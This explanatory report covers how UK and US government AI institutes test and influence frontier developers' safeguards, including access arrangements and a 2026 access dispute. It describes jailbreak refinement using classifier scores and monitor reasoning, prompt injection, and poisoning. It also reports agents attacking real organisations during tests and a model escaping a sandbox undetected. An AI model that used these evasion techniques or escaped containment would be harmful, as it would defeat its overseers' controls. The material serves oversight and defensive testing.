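# How government AI safety institutes influence the safeguards of frontier AI developers

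## What government AI institutes are and what they try to change

Government AI safety institutes are state-funded technical bodies that test the most capable AI models and research ways to make them safer. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Their work concerns the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known in the field as frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies fit their models with safeguards, technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or working code for a cyberattack. The institutes deal with developers largely by voluntary agreement, so an institute that wants a better safeguard has to persuade the company to build one.

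### The British institute

Britain's institute was the first. It grew out of a government team called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on 2 November, during the week of the first AI Safety Summit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government presented it as a permanent version of the taskforce.

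The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why ministers wanted a state body for AI safety. Developers were running most tests of advanced models themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not check the results. Some tests also depend on classified information. For example, a tester may need it to judge whether a model's advice about a weapon is both correct and dangerous. The paper gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Early tests would cover dual-use capabilities (skills such as chemistry or hacking that can be used for good or harm), harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the security of AI systems and their safeguards,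 and loss of control, in which the people overseeing a model can no longer direct it.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put the focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Bias and freedom of speech were no longer part of the focus. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile fully with the 2023 paper, which listed bias among the early subjects for testing, along with weapons and hacking. Loss of control remained a concern after the name change. Ten days later, in a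 ministerial statement that Parallel Parliament published under *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and adds that it develops and tests mitigations. A mitigation is anything a developer does to lower a risk from its model, including safeguards, a restricted release or tighter security inside the company. Research on mitigations was a minor item in a long list of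 plans in 2023, but the institute now mentions it in the second sentence of its description of itself.

### The American institute and the international network

The United States and Singapore created national bodies at about the same time as Britain. The US AI Safety Institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and works with industry on technical standards. NIST records show that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The centre stayed inside NIST, which made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

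On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. As a result, CAISI had become CAISSI by late October. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but CAISSI's documents use "SI" as a replacement for "AI".

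NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign adversaries' models for problems such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off. It represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the U.S. government considers burdensome, a duty that the U.S. Department of Commerce had already given to CAISI. The list does not include loss of control or a general duty to develop mitigations, although CAISSI does help to write guidelines on securing AI systems. The British and American institutes thus overlap most in testing for weapons and hacking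 capabilities.

The British and American institutes both belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). In its mission statement, the network set out to align its members' research, testing and guidance. This matters to a developer that sells the same model in all these places, because institutes with different methods can reach different verdicts on it. Britain and the United States began working together earlier, signing an agreement in April 2024 and running several joint tests by that November, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott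 and Leung, the British institute's director and chief technology officer.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members wanted a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable ways of measuring AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The British institute, the American institute and the network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names within ten months.

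### What a test by an institute does not mean

AISI does not approve models or endorse the safety of any particular model. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". The founding paper had already ruled out calling any system "safe" and left release decisions to others.

Buyers and users cannot infer that a model is safe from the fact that AISI has tested it. A tester who gets a model to write a working attack on a computer system has proved that the model can do it, but one who fails has proved much less, because a more patient attacker or a better prompt may succeed later. The UK government acknowledged at the outset that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities or give assurance that its safeguards work. AISI also withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. Its findings change a product only if someone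 at the company acts on them.

### Four kinds of safeguard

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* divides the safeguards on a hosted model into model-level, system-level, access and maintenance safeguards. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a partner, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

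Model-level safeguards are part of the model itself. AISI gives the example of safety training, in which the developer trains the model to refuse requests such as one for help breaking into other people's equipment.

The man tries again, this time saying that he is writing a thriller and the break-in has to be technically accurate. The refusal training fails, and the model begins to produce the code. The next defence is a system-level safeguard, which is software that the developer runs around the model. AISI's example is a real-time monitor. Such a monitor is often a classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks the harmful ones. The output contains attack code regardless of the story, so the classifier cuts the answer off. If he keeps trying, the developer can close his account.

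A woman who tests routers for their manufacturer needs the same code for an honest purpose. Access safeguards determine who may use which model, so the developer checks her identity and employer, then gives her a version with fewer restrictions. AISI counts as an access safeguard any arrangement that gives vetted people and organisations access to less safeguarded or more advanced systems. Without one, the developer must either refuse her or also serve the man who wants the code for a dishonest purpose.

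Some weeks later, a hobbyist discovers that the router request gets past both the model and the classifier if the user writes it in a home-made code. Maintenance safeguards let the developer deal with such discoveries after release, and AISI's example is repairing vulnerabilities quickly. The developer needs a way to receive the hobbyist's report, people who can reproduce the trick, and a quick way to retrain the classifier. It then has to check that the trick fails and that ordinary questions about routers still get answers.

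The four kinds of safeguard make up for one another's failures only as long as the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the man could run one on his own laptop. No monitor would check the exchange, nobody would vet him, and the developer could not fix his copy. AISI calls system-level, access and maintenance safeguards "largely infeasible" for such models. Refusal training is fragile too, because a user can remove it with further training. There are also ways around the safeguards on hosted models, and AISI warns of insiders and of services that let customers train a model further. All four kinds address misuse by people. A model that worked against its own developer would require other defences, which AISI studies separately.

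### The vocabulary of testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. When outsiders test a model before its developer releases it, this is called pre-deployment testing. AISI combines several methods because no single test is conclusive. The quickest is an automated benchmark, a standard set of questions. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI. Experts chose questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps them private so that models cannot learn them in advance (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

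An uplift study measures how much a model helps people beyond what they already know. Researchers have some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, as in a medical trial, and compare how well they do. Scale's research lead described the DualChem benchmark as another way to study how much uplift a novice can get, but a benchmark doesn't measure what a novice could do with the model's answers.

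For many capability tests, the institute needs a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that the developer gives to trusted testers. When the ordinary version refuses to explain a step in making a toxin, the tester cannot tell whether the model could have explained it. Even with the helpful-only version, testers must use better tools, prompts or more computing time to get the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is.

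Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses found. Red teamers who attack safeguards look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The thriller story might work only for the router. If the hobbyist's home-made code also got the model to answer questions about malware and poisons, it would be a universal jailbreak, which is far more serious because one person could work it out once and hand it to anyone.

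### The channels of influence

An institute can affect a developer's safeguards in five main ways.

- It can show that a risk is real. If a dangerous-capability evaluation finds that a model gives useful help with a weapon, the developer has a reason to build a safeguard where it had none, or to delay or restrict the release.
- It can find weaknesses. Red teamers attack the safeguards, tell the developer what got through, and often attack again after the repair.
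- It can measure strength. An estimate of how much time and skill an attacker needs to break a safeguard lets the developer compare one version with the next and decide whether the protection matches the danger.
- It can publish methods, which also reach companies that the institute has never tested. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comment on draft practices for uplift studies, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).
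- It can advise governments, which hold powers that the institute lacks. Until the end of September 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

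## How a government builds a safeguards team

All five channels require staff whose work a developer's own engineers will take seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already employ people to attack and repair safeguards, so these companies gain little from an official who can only repeat what their employees know. An institute is useful when its researchers find a weakness that the company missed, or know something about real criminals and spies that the company cannot find out.

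When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the British government's technology department had one AI researcher, as he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 he had more than 30 technical researchers. In January 2024 the institute was also looking for a chief information security officer to strengthen its defences against hackers and build partnerships with AI firms, according to a recruitment notice on Wired-Gov. It makes sense to give both tasks to one person, since a company is unlikely to share an unreleased model with an institute that it expects to be hacked.

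### The decision to work on mitigations

The AI Security Institute at first concentrated on building tests. In March 2025 it announced that it would also conduct and fund research to improve safeguards, because the gap between what models could do and the available mitigations was "growing fast". A tester can stop after showing that a model writes good ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A mitigation researcher has to find a way to detect the ransomware without blocking programmers who write ordinary encryption software, and then try to evade that detection.

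The institute advertised for research scientists and engineers for three teams. The Control and Alignment teams study models that might act against their own developers. The Safeguards Analysis team deals with attackers, and the institute gave it three problems to work on.

The first problem is the misuse of hosted models, where the developer can use all four kinds of safeguard. This problem includes attacks through fine-tuning services, in which a customer trains the model further on examples chosen to weaken its refusals. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says the team is also interested in monitoring that runs after a conversation has ended. This later review can connect many harmless-looking questions from the same account, while a classifier that checks answers before the user sees them has to work quickly, often on one exchange at a time.

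In a third-party attack, the user is honest. Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to summarise her e-mail, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward her company's contracts to a stranger. Researchers call this prompt injection. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this problem, because the office worker's request was harmless. To collect examples, the institute set up a challenge in which members of the public tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in data the agents read. An attacker can also plant material in a model's training data (data poisoning) or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves (model poisoning).

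The remaining problem is the misuse of open-weight models. Developers have to build in most of the protection before release, because they lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Another is unlearning, in which researchers try to remove a narrow piece of knowledge from a trained model without making it worse at everything else. The institute is studying whether any workable solution exists and how society could cope better with the misuse of these models.

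### Attackers and subject specialists

A machine-learning researcher who gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium has shown that the refusal training failed, but she probably can't tell whether the instructions would work. They may read like a textbook but leave out an essential step. A microbiologist would notice the omission, but he may never see the instructions because he doesn't know how to get past the model's refusal. An intelligence analyst can assess whether anyone who wants such a weapon also has the laboratory and the patience to make it. Together they can tell the developer which attackers the failure would help and how much, so the company can decide how urgently to fix it.

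The AI Security Institute told applicants that machine-learning experience was helpful for most technical jobs, but that some of its most valuable recruits would know more about another field, such as cybersecurity. In July 2025 it began looking for specialists in AI-assisted cybercrime, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

The research agenda describes how cyber and AI specialists work together to test models' hacking skills. The institute had built more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills, which it can run quickly on a new model. It found that these tests often underestimate what a model can do, because a skilled attacker keeps trying after a first attempt fails. So it also has the specialists work as one team to push the model as far as they can. They record how little human help an AI agent needs to finish a task. This matters directly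 for safeguards because an agent that a beginner can run endangers far more systems than one that needs an expert's help.

Similarly, the Safeguards Analysis team works with the institute's cyber and science teams to describe different types of attacker and the routes each might take. It has also planned studies of how people's background, training and teamwork affect their ability to break safeguards. The institute's own jailbreakers are a poor guide to these effects because they are much better at breaking safeguards than most criminals.

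The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that defends the country's computer systems. It contributes knowledge of existing threats. The institute works with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research partnership, to identify ways AI could enable a seriously harmful attack. It then works out what skills a model would need for each one and how expert the user would have to be, and uses this to build its tests. The NCSC also works closely with the Safeguards Analysis team. The Home Office and law enforcement play a similar part for ordinary crime, and the institute then tells developers which criminal requests their models fail to refuse.

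Large developers hire their own microbiologists and hackers, but no developer can hire people with access to a government's current intelligence about who is trying to attack what. I think this access is the strongest reason for a state to have a safeguards team. Secrecy limits its value, though, because an institute may have to ask a company to act on a warning without showing it the evidence.

### Money, computers and pay

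As of June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million for each financial year. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, almost twice the institute's annual funding, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American institute started with far less, as Congress allowed it no more than $10 million for the 2024 financial year. It has also drawn on outside partners, as it did for Scale AI's chemistry benchmark.

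The British institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. These machines are useful for studying open-weight models and for training automated attackers. They are less useful for testing closed models, which run on computers that the developer or its partner controls. Testing either kind of model can be expensive. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests could understate the danger from hacking and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute that runs out of money before it finds a danger could therefore report that the model is harmless.

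Companies can ease this shortage, but their help makes a public body somewhat less independent. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give up to £200 million in model credits to a separate British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which the Treasury announced on the same day as the institute's extra money.

Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many of the people the AI Security Institute needs. The institute offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance, according to an advertisement on Jobs Radar. The advertised post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. The institute's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, a policy post, had a salary of £40,415 to £48,620. The range for its *Director AISI* post was £100,000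 to £162,500 in 2026, which overlaps with the range for technical recruits.

Companies still pay more than the institute does, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts recruiting technical talent among the institute's successes. The institute can offer researchers early access to models from several rival companies, which no single developer can match, and the chance to publish and to work close to ministers.

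The institute also had to change how it hired. It approached the recruitment regulator in 2024 because it wanted "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields", according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Technical applicants typically sent a CV and a short statement, sat a technical interview and a take-home coding test, and then had two to four more interviews. They didn't have to answer in the rigid formats common in civil service interviews. Many technical jobs were open to people of nearly any nationality, but other staff had to meet the normal civil service nationality rules.

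### Paying outsiders to do research

Many good researchers will never join a government, so the institute also funds researchers who work elsewhere. By March 2025 it had set up the Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000 to academics and non-profit organisations. The larger Alignment Project supports research on making AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million and 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 per project.

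The institute's researchers help decide what outsiders work on. They break a large problem into smaller ones, publish the list, and invite proposals. This lets a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety take up one piece without first understanding the whole field. Beaumont, then the institute's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the year's grant programmes attracted thousands of proposals.

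Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them, for example by moving into research funding. The danger is real, since the people best able to judge the thousands of proposals are also the people who test models. But the problems of open-weight models and alignment are too large for a team of a hundred. Grants seem good value for work that needs no secret information or unreleased models, but a poor substitute for in-house staff when the work requires either.

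### Staff who move and ministers who pay

Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it deals with. Jade Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this background know how a developer makes decisions before a release and which fixes its engineers could finish in a week.

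Moves from government to a developer are more awkward. A researcher who joins a developer brings knowledge of its rivals' weaknesses, and one who hopes to join may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. A dispute at another public body shows how hard such conflicts are to manage. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in this. In her letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. Stepping out would work badly in a safeguards team, because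 a handful of companies account for much of its work.

In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of the rules on outside jobs for senior civil servants and special advisers, with recommendations for modernising them. Strict rules that make specialists wait a long time before returning to industry give them a good reason not to enter government.

The AI Security Institute has changed directors often. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, held the post a year later. By the end of November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Developers' trust rests partly on personal relationships, and new leaders must rebuild some of them.

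Ministers decide how much the institute can spend, so it has to keep their support as well as the developers'. In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for an experienced official to help "ensure AISI has the political backing to do its most important work". Ministers have so far been generous, and the £120 million came only three months after they split up the institute's parent department. But a single bad budget could break up a research team that takes years to assemble. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified voluntary cooperation and access to talent as the two things that had made the institute's work possible, and called on the government to protect both.

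### What a smaller country could copy

A country with ten researchers and a modest budget can start with Inspect, Britain's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it. The British institute has also released InspectCyber, for hacking tests, and ControlArena, for experiments on restraining models that might work against their developers. With these tools, a new team can spend its time on the tests instead of on building software to run them.

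The hiring rules are easy to copy. A technical allowance, an interview that tests programming, and an exemption from nationality requirements would all help a small state that has few specialists. It could also borrow specialists from other countries. Britain and Canada, for example, agreed in 2024 to create routes for staff to work at each other's institutes. A small state probably also has a national cyber agency, which could provide knowledge of real attackers, as the NCSC does in Britain.

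A small team can work on two of the three safeguards problems without a developer's permission. It can test ways to protect open-weight models and study prompt injection using agents already on sale. It could also check whether safeguards work as well in its own language as in English, and a small country may have better experts on this than the developer. Early access to unreleased models is much harder to get, because a company has to agree to it.

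## How institutes get access to unreleased models and safeguards

An institute that tests a chatbot only through an account anyone can open learns what a criminal with the same account could learn, and only after the developer has released the model. To find problems earlier and explain them, testers need things that only the developer can give them, such as unfinished models, safeguards still in development and the company's internal rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe what the two companies had given the British and American institutes. Both companies had an interest in looking open, but their lists are specific enough to show how each kind of access helps a tester.

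### From an ordinary account to the inside of the safeguards

A tester with an ordinary account sees only an answer or a refusal. If her request for help with a toxin fails, she can't tell whether the model refused, a classifier cut off the answer, or the model didn't know. After enough attempts, the company may close her account. The public product is still worth testing, even for testers with better access, because it is the complete system that real attackers face. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf. This helped the team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites.

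Institutes can test open-weight models without such an arrangement. The AI Security Institute, for example, has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found their hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

For a closed model, early access mainly gives testers time. In 2025 the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy from one point in its development, to see whether it acted as its developer intended. Anthropic could still change the model after such a test, which makes early testing useful but also means that the results may not hold for the released model.

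Helpful-only models help testers measure capabilities, and Anthropic found that they also let testers score harmful answers precisely. A jailbreak can make a model's answer less accurate or complete. For example, a model that has to write in an invented cipher may leave out a step or get a quantity wrong. A tester can ask the helpful-only version the same question and compare the two answers to see how much of the dangerous content the jailbroken answer retains.

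Anthropic gave testers a range of model versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them running. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. If the attack worked until they switched on the classifier that reads users' requests, for example, they would know that the classifier had stopped it and could concentrate on getting past it.

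Both companies also shared prototypes of their safeguards. Anthropic gave the institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, and the institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. A developer can change a prototype more easily than a safeguard that millions of customers already depend on, which matters most when the weakness is in the basic design. One universal jailbreak found by the testers led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

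Testers need to know what the developer meant to block. If a model explains how a virus spreads between people, the answer may be a safeguard failure, or it may be information the company wants nurses and students to have. OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse. Anthropic shared detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. It also described how its safeguards fitted together and which weaknesses it already knew about, so that testers would know where to look. This information would also help a criminal, so an institute has to guard it as carefully as the model.

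A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the system blocks the exchange if the score is too high. An outsider learns only whether a message got through, but Anthropic let the testers see the scores. For example, suppose the system blocks anything above 0.5 and a tester's request scores 0.93. She rewrites it as a question about an old chemistry paper, and the score falls to 0.71. An outsider would see only that both requests were blocked, but the tester can see that the new wording works better, so she keeps refining it.

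OpenAI let AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which are models that reason in writing before deciding whether an exchange is harmful. A tester can tell from a score how close she is to getting past a monitor, and the written reasoning may also show her why it allowed or blocked a request. If a monitor accepted a request because the user claimed to work at a vaccine laboratory, she would try the same claim with a more harmful request.

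OpenAI also switched off its account bans and some of its mitigations during testing. Red teamers send so many forbidden requests that a working ban system would soon lock them out, and switching off one defence lets them examine the one behind it. However, they also find some failures that a real attacker would have great trouble reaching. For example, a criminal might be banned long before finding a jailbreak that takes hundreds of flagged attempts to develop. Such a jailbreak is still a weakness, but the developer needs to know which defences were off when the testers found it.

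Removing safeguards can make a test dangerous, so an institute that asks for an unprotected model needs a secure place to run it. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes a similar accident at OpenAI in July, when models whose cyber safeguards the company had weakened for a test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

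Testers also benefit from access to the developer's engineers. Anthropic kept daily lines of communication open during critical phases, and OpenAI's teams met AISI about once a week. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special configurations in response to AISI's findings. A tester with only an ordinary account can't request a version of the system that would help explain a strange result.

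### What stays closed

Neither company said it had shared the model's weights, its training data or records of customers' real conversations. Testers need the weights to examine the model's internal workings for themselves, and the conversations to count how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use. They also depend on the developer to choose which models they see and to tell them truthfully how a test version differs from the product.

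### The agreements behind the access

Companies grant this access under voluntary agreements. OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign with both the British and the American institute, and Anthropic also has an agreement with each. In December 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with AISI by signing a research memorandum of understanding, a type of agreement that usually has no legal force. Microsoft began working with AISI in May 2026 to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards and to research how society can withstand harm from AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also made agreements with CAISI by 2026.

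Testing began before many of these agreements. By February 2024, AISI had started testing models before their release. According to AISI, its April 2024 agreement with the American institute provided for sharing access to models. The two institutes' joint tests that year covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic says its work with both institutes began with consultations and grew into continuing tests at various stages of a model's development.

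Much less is public about the terms of access. In their 2025 accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI described what they had shared, but not how much notice they must give before a release, who decides what an institute may publish, or what happens if a company refuses a request. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer that withholds a model has broken a promise.

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its launch, but now have as little as five days. It also reports that the rising cost of computing adds to the pressure. The weekly pace of AISI's work with OpenAI would allow about five rounds of attack and repair in five weeks, but only one in five days. In that time, a tester can run automated tests and report an obvious flaw, but the developer may have to launch before anyone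 has checked the repair. OpenAI avoided some of this difficulty in 2025 by working with AISI continuously instead of only around a single launch.

Some confidentiality is unavoidable when a company shares its unreleased products and known weaknesses. AISI sometimes also withholds the developer's name when it publishes a result. In December 2026 it reported on a model code-named DERWENT, without naming the developer. AISI had told the model to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. In the weakest sandbox, DERWENT escaped without setting off an alarm in 32% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anonymity may persuade a company to share a model it would otherwise withhold, but customers who see the figure don't know which company to question.

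### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. According to TechSpot, Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers to the general public, but it has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and scientific work, and only approved organisations may use it. AISI could open an account and test Fable 5.1 behind its safeguards, but it could not use Mythos 5.1 to see what the same model did with fewer safeguards.

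Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies.

Anthropic had reason to be careful, because over the summer the Commerce Department had worried that users could get round the safeguards on an earlier generation of Mythos, and the Trump administration had temporarily banned its export. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the White House was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But OpenAI let AISI test its new Astra model at about the time Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, even though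 OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical". A complete American ban on sharing models with Britain therefore seems unlikely to have been in place then.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, but neither company would comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

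Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's report. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to these models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. The evidence for this is weaker than for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic itself described as limited to American organisations.

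A senior American official told Politico that testing in the United States first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Four days after Politico's report, AISI said in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it had tested the model before its public release. Either American testers had already finished with Astra when AISI tested it, or officials had applied the policy less strictly than the quotation suggests.

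AISI could not have run all its usual tests in September anyway, because it had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the accident it disclosed in August. It resumed most testing around the start of October, once it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tested Astra in simulations where no action could reach a real computer. It could have tested Mythos 5.1 the same way, but it would have had to postpone the most realistic attacks.

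### Should American testers go first?

The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that is good at hacking may find unknown flaws in a hospital's network or a power company's controls. Getting the model first gives American testers time to look for such flaws and repair them. Each additional group with access also gives spies another target. The risk is greater with AISI than with an ordinary customer because AISI asks for models with their safeguards switched off. AISI's accident in August gave cautious officials another reason to hesitate, though OpenAI's own accident shows that keeping a model in the United States does not make testing safe.

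This argument is strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was supplying only to approved American organisations. It is much weaker for a model already released to the public, because criminals can start attacking its safeguards while AISI waits for the deeper access that would help it find the weaknesses first. The official also said that the White House had made the request "because they're American companies", which explains why Washington has influence over them but not why a delay would make anyone safer.

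The delay matters more when developers give short notice. If a developer allows five days for outside testing and American officials use all five, AISI gets the model on the day of its release. The two institutes could test at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024, or the White House could ask developers for a longer period before launch. Americans are also worse off when AISI has to wait. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the resulting repairs protect customers in both countries.

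*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the dispute led to fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. Britain would then depend on tests designed by a government that had declined to publish its testing framework. British officials would not know which tests it had run on a model when they decided whether hospitals and banks could safely use it.

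### Testing after the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The interruption lasted less than six weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, but Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out in that time.

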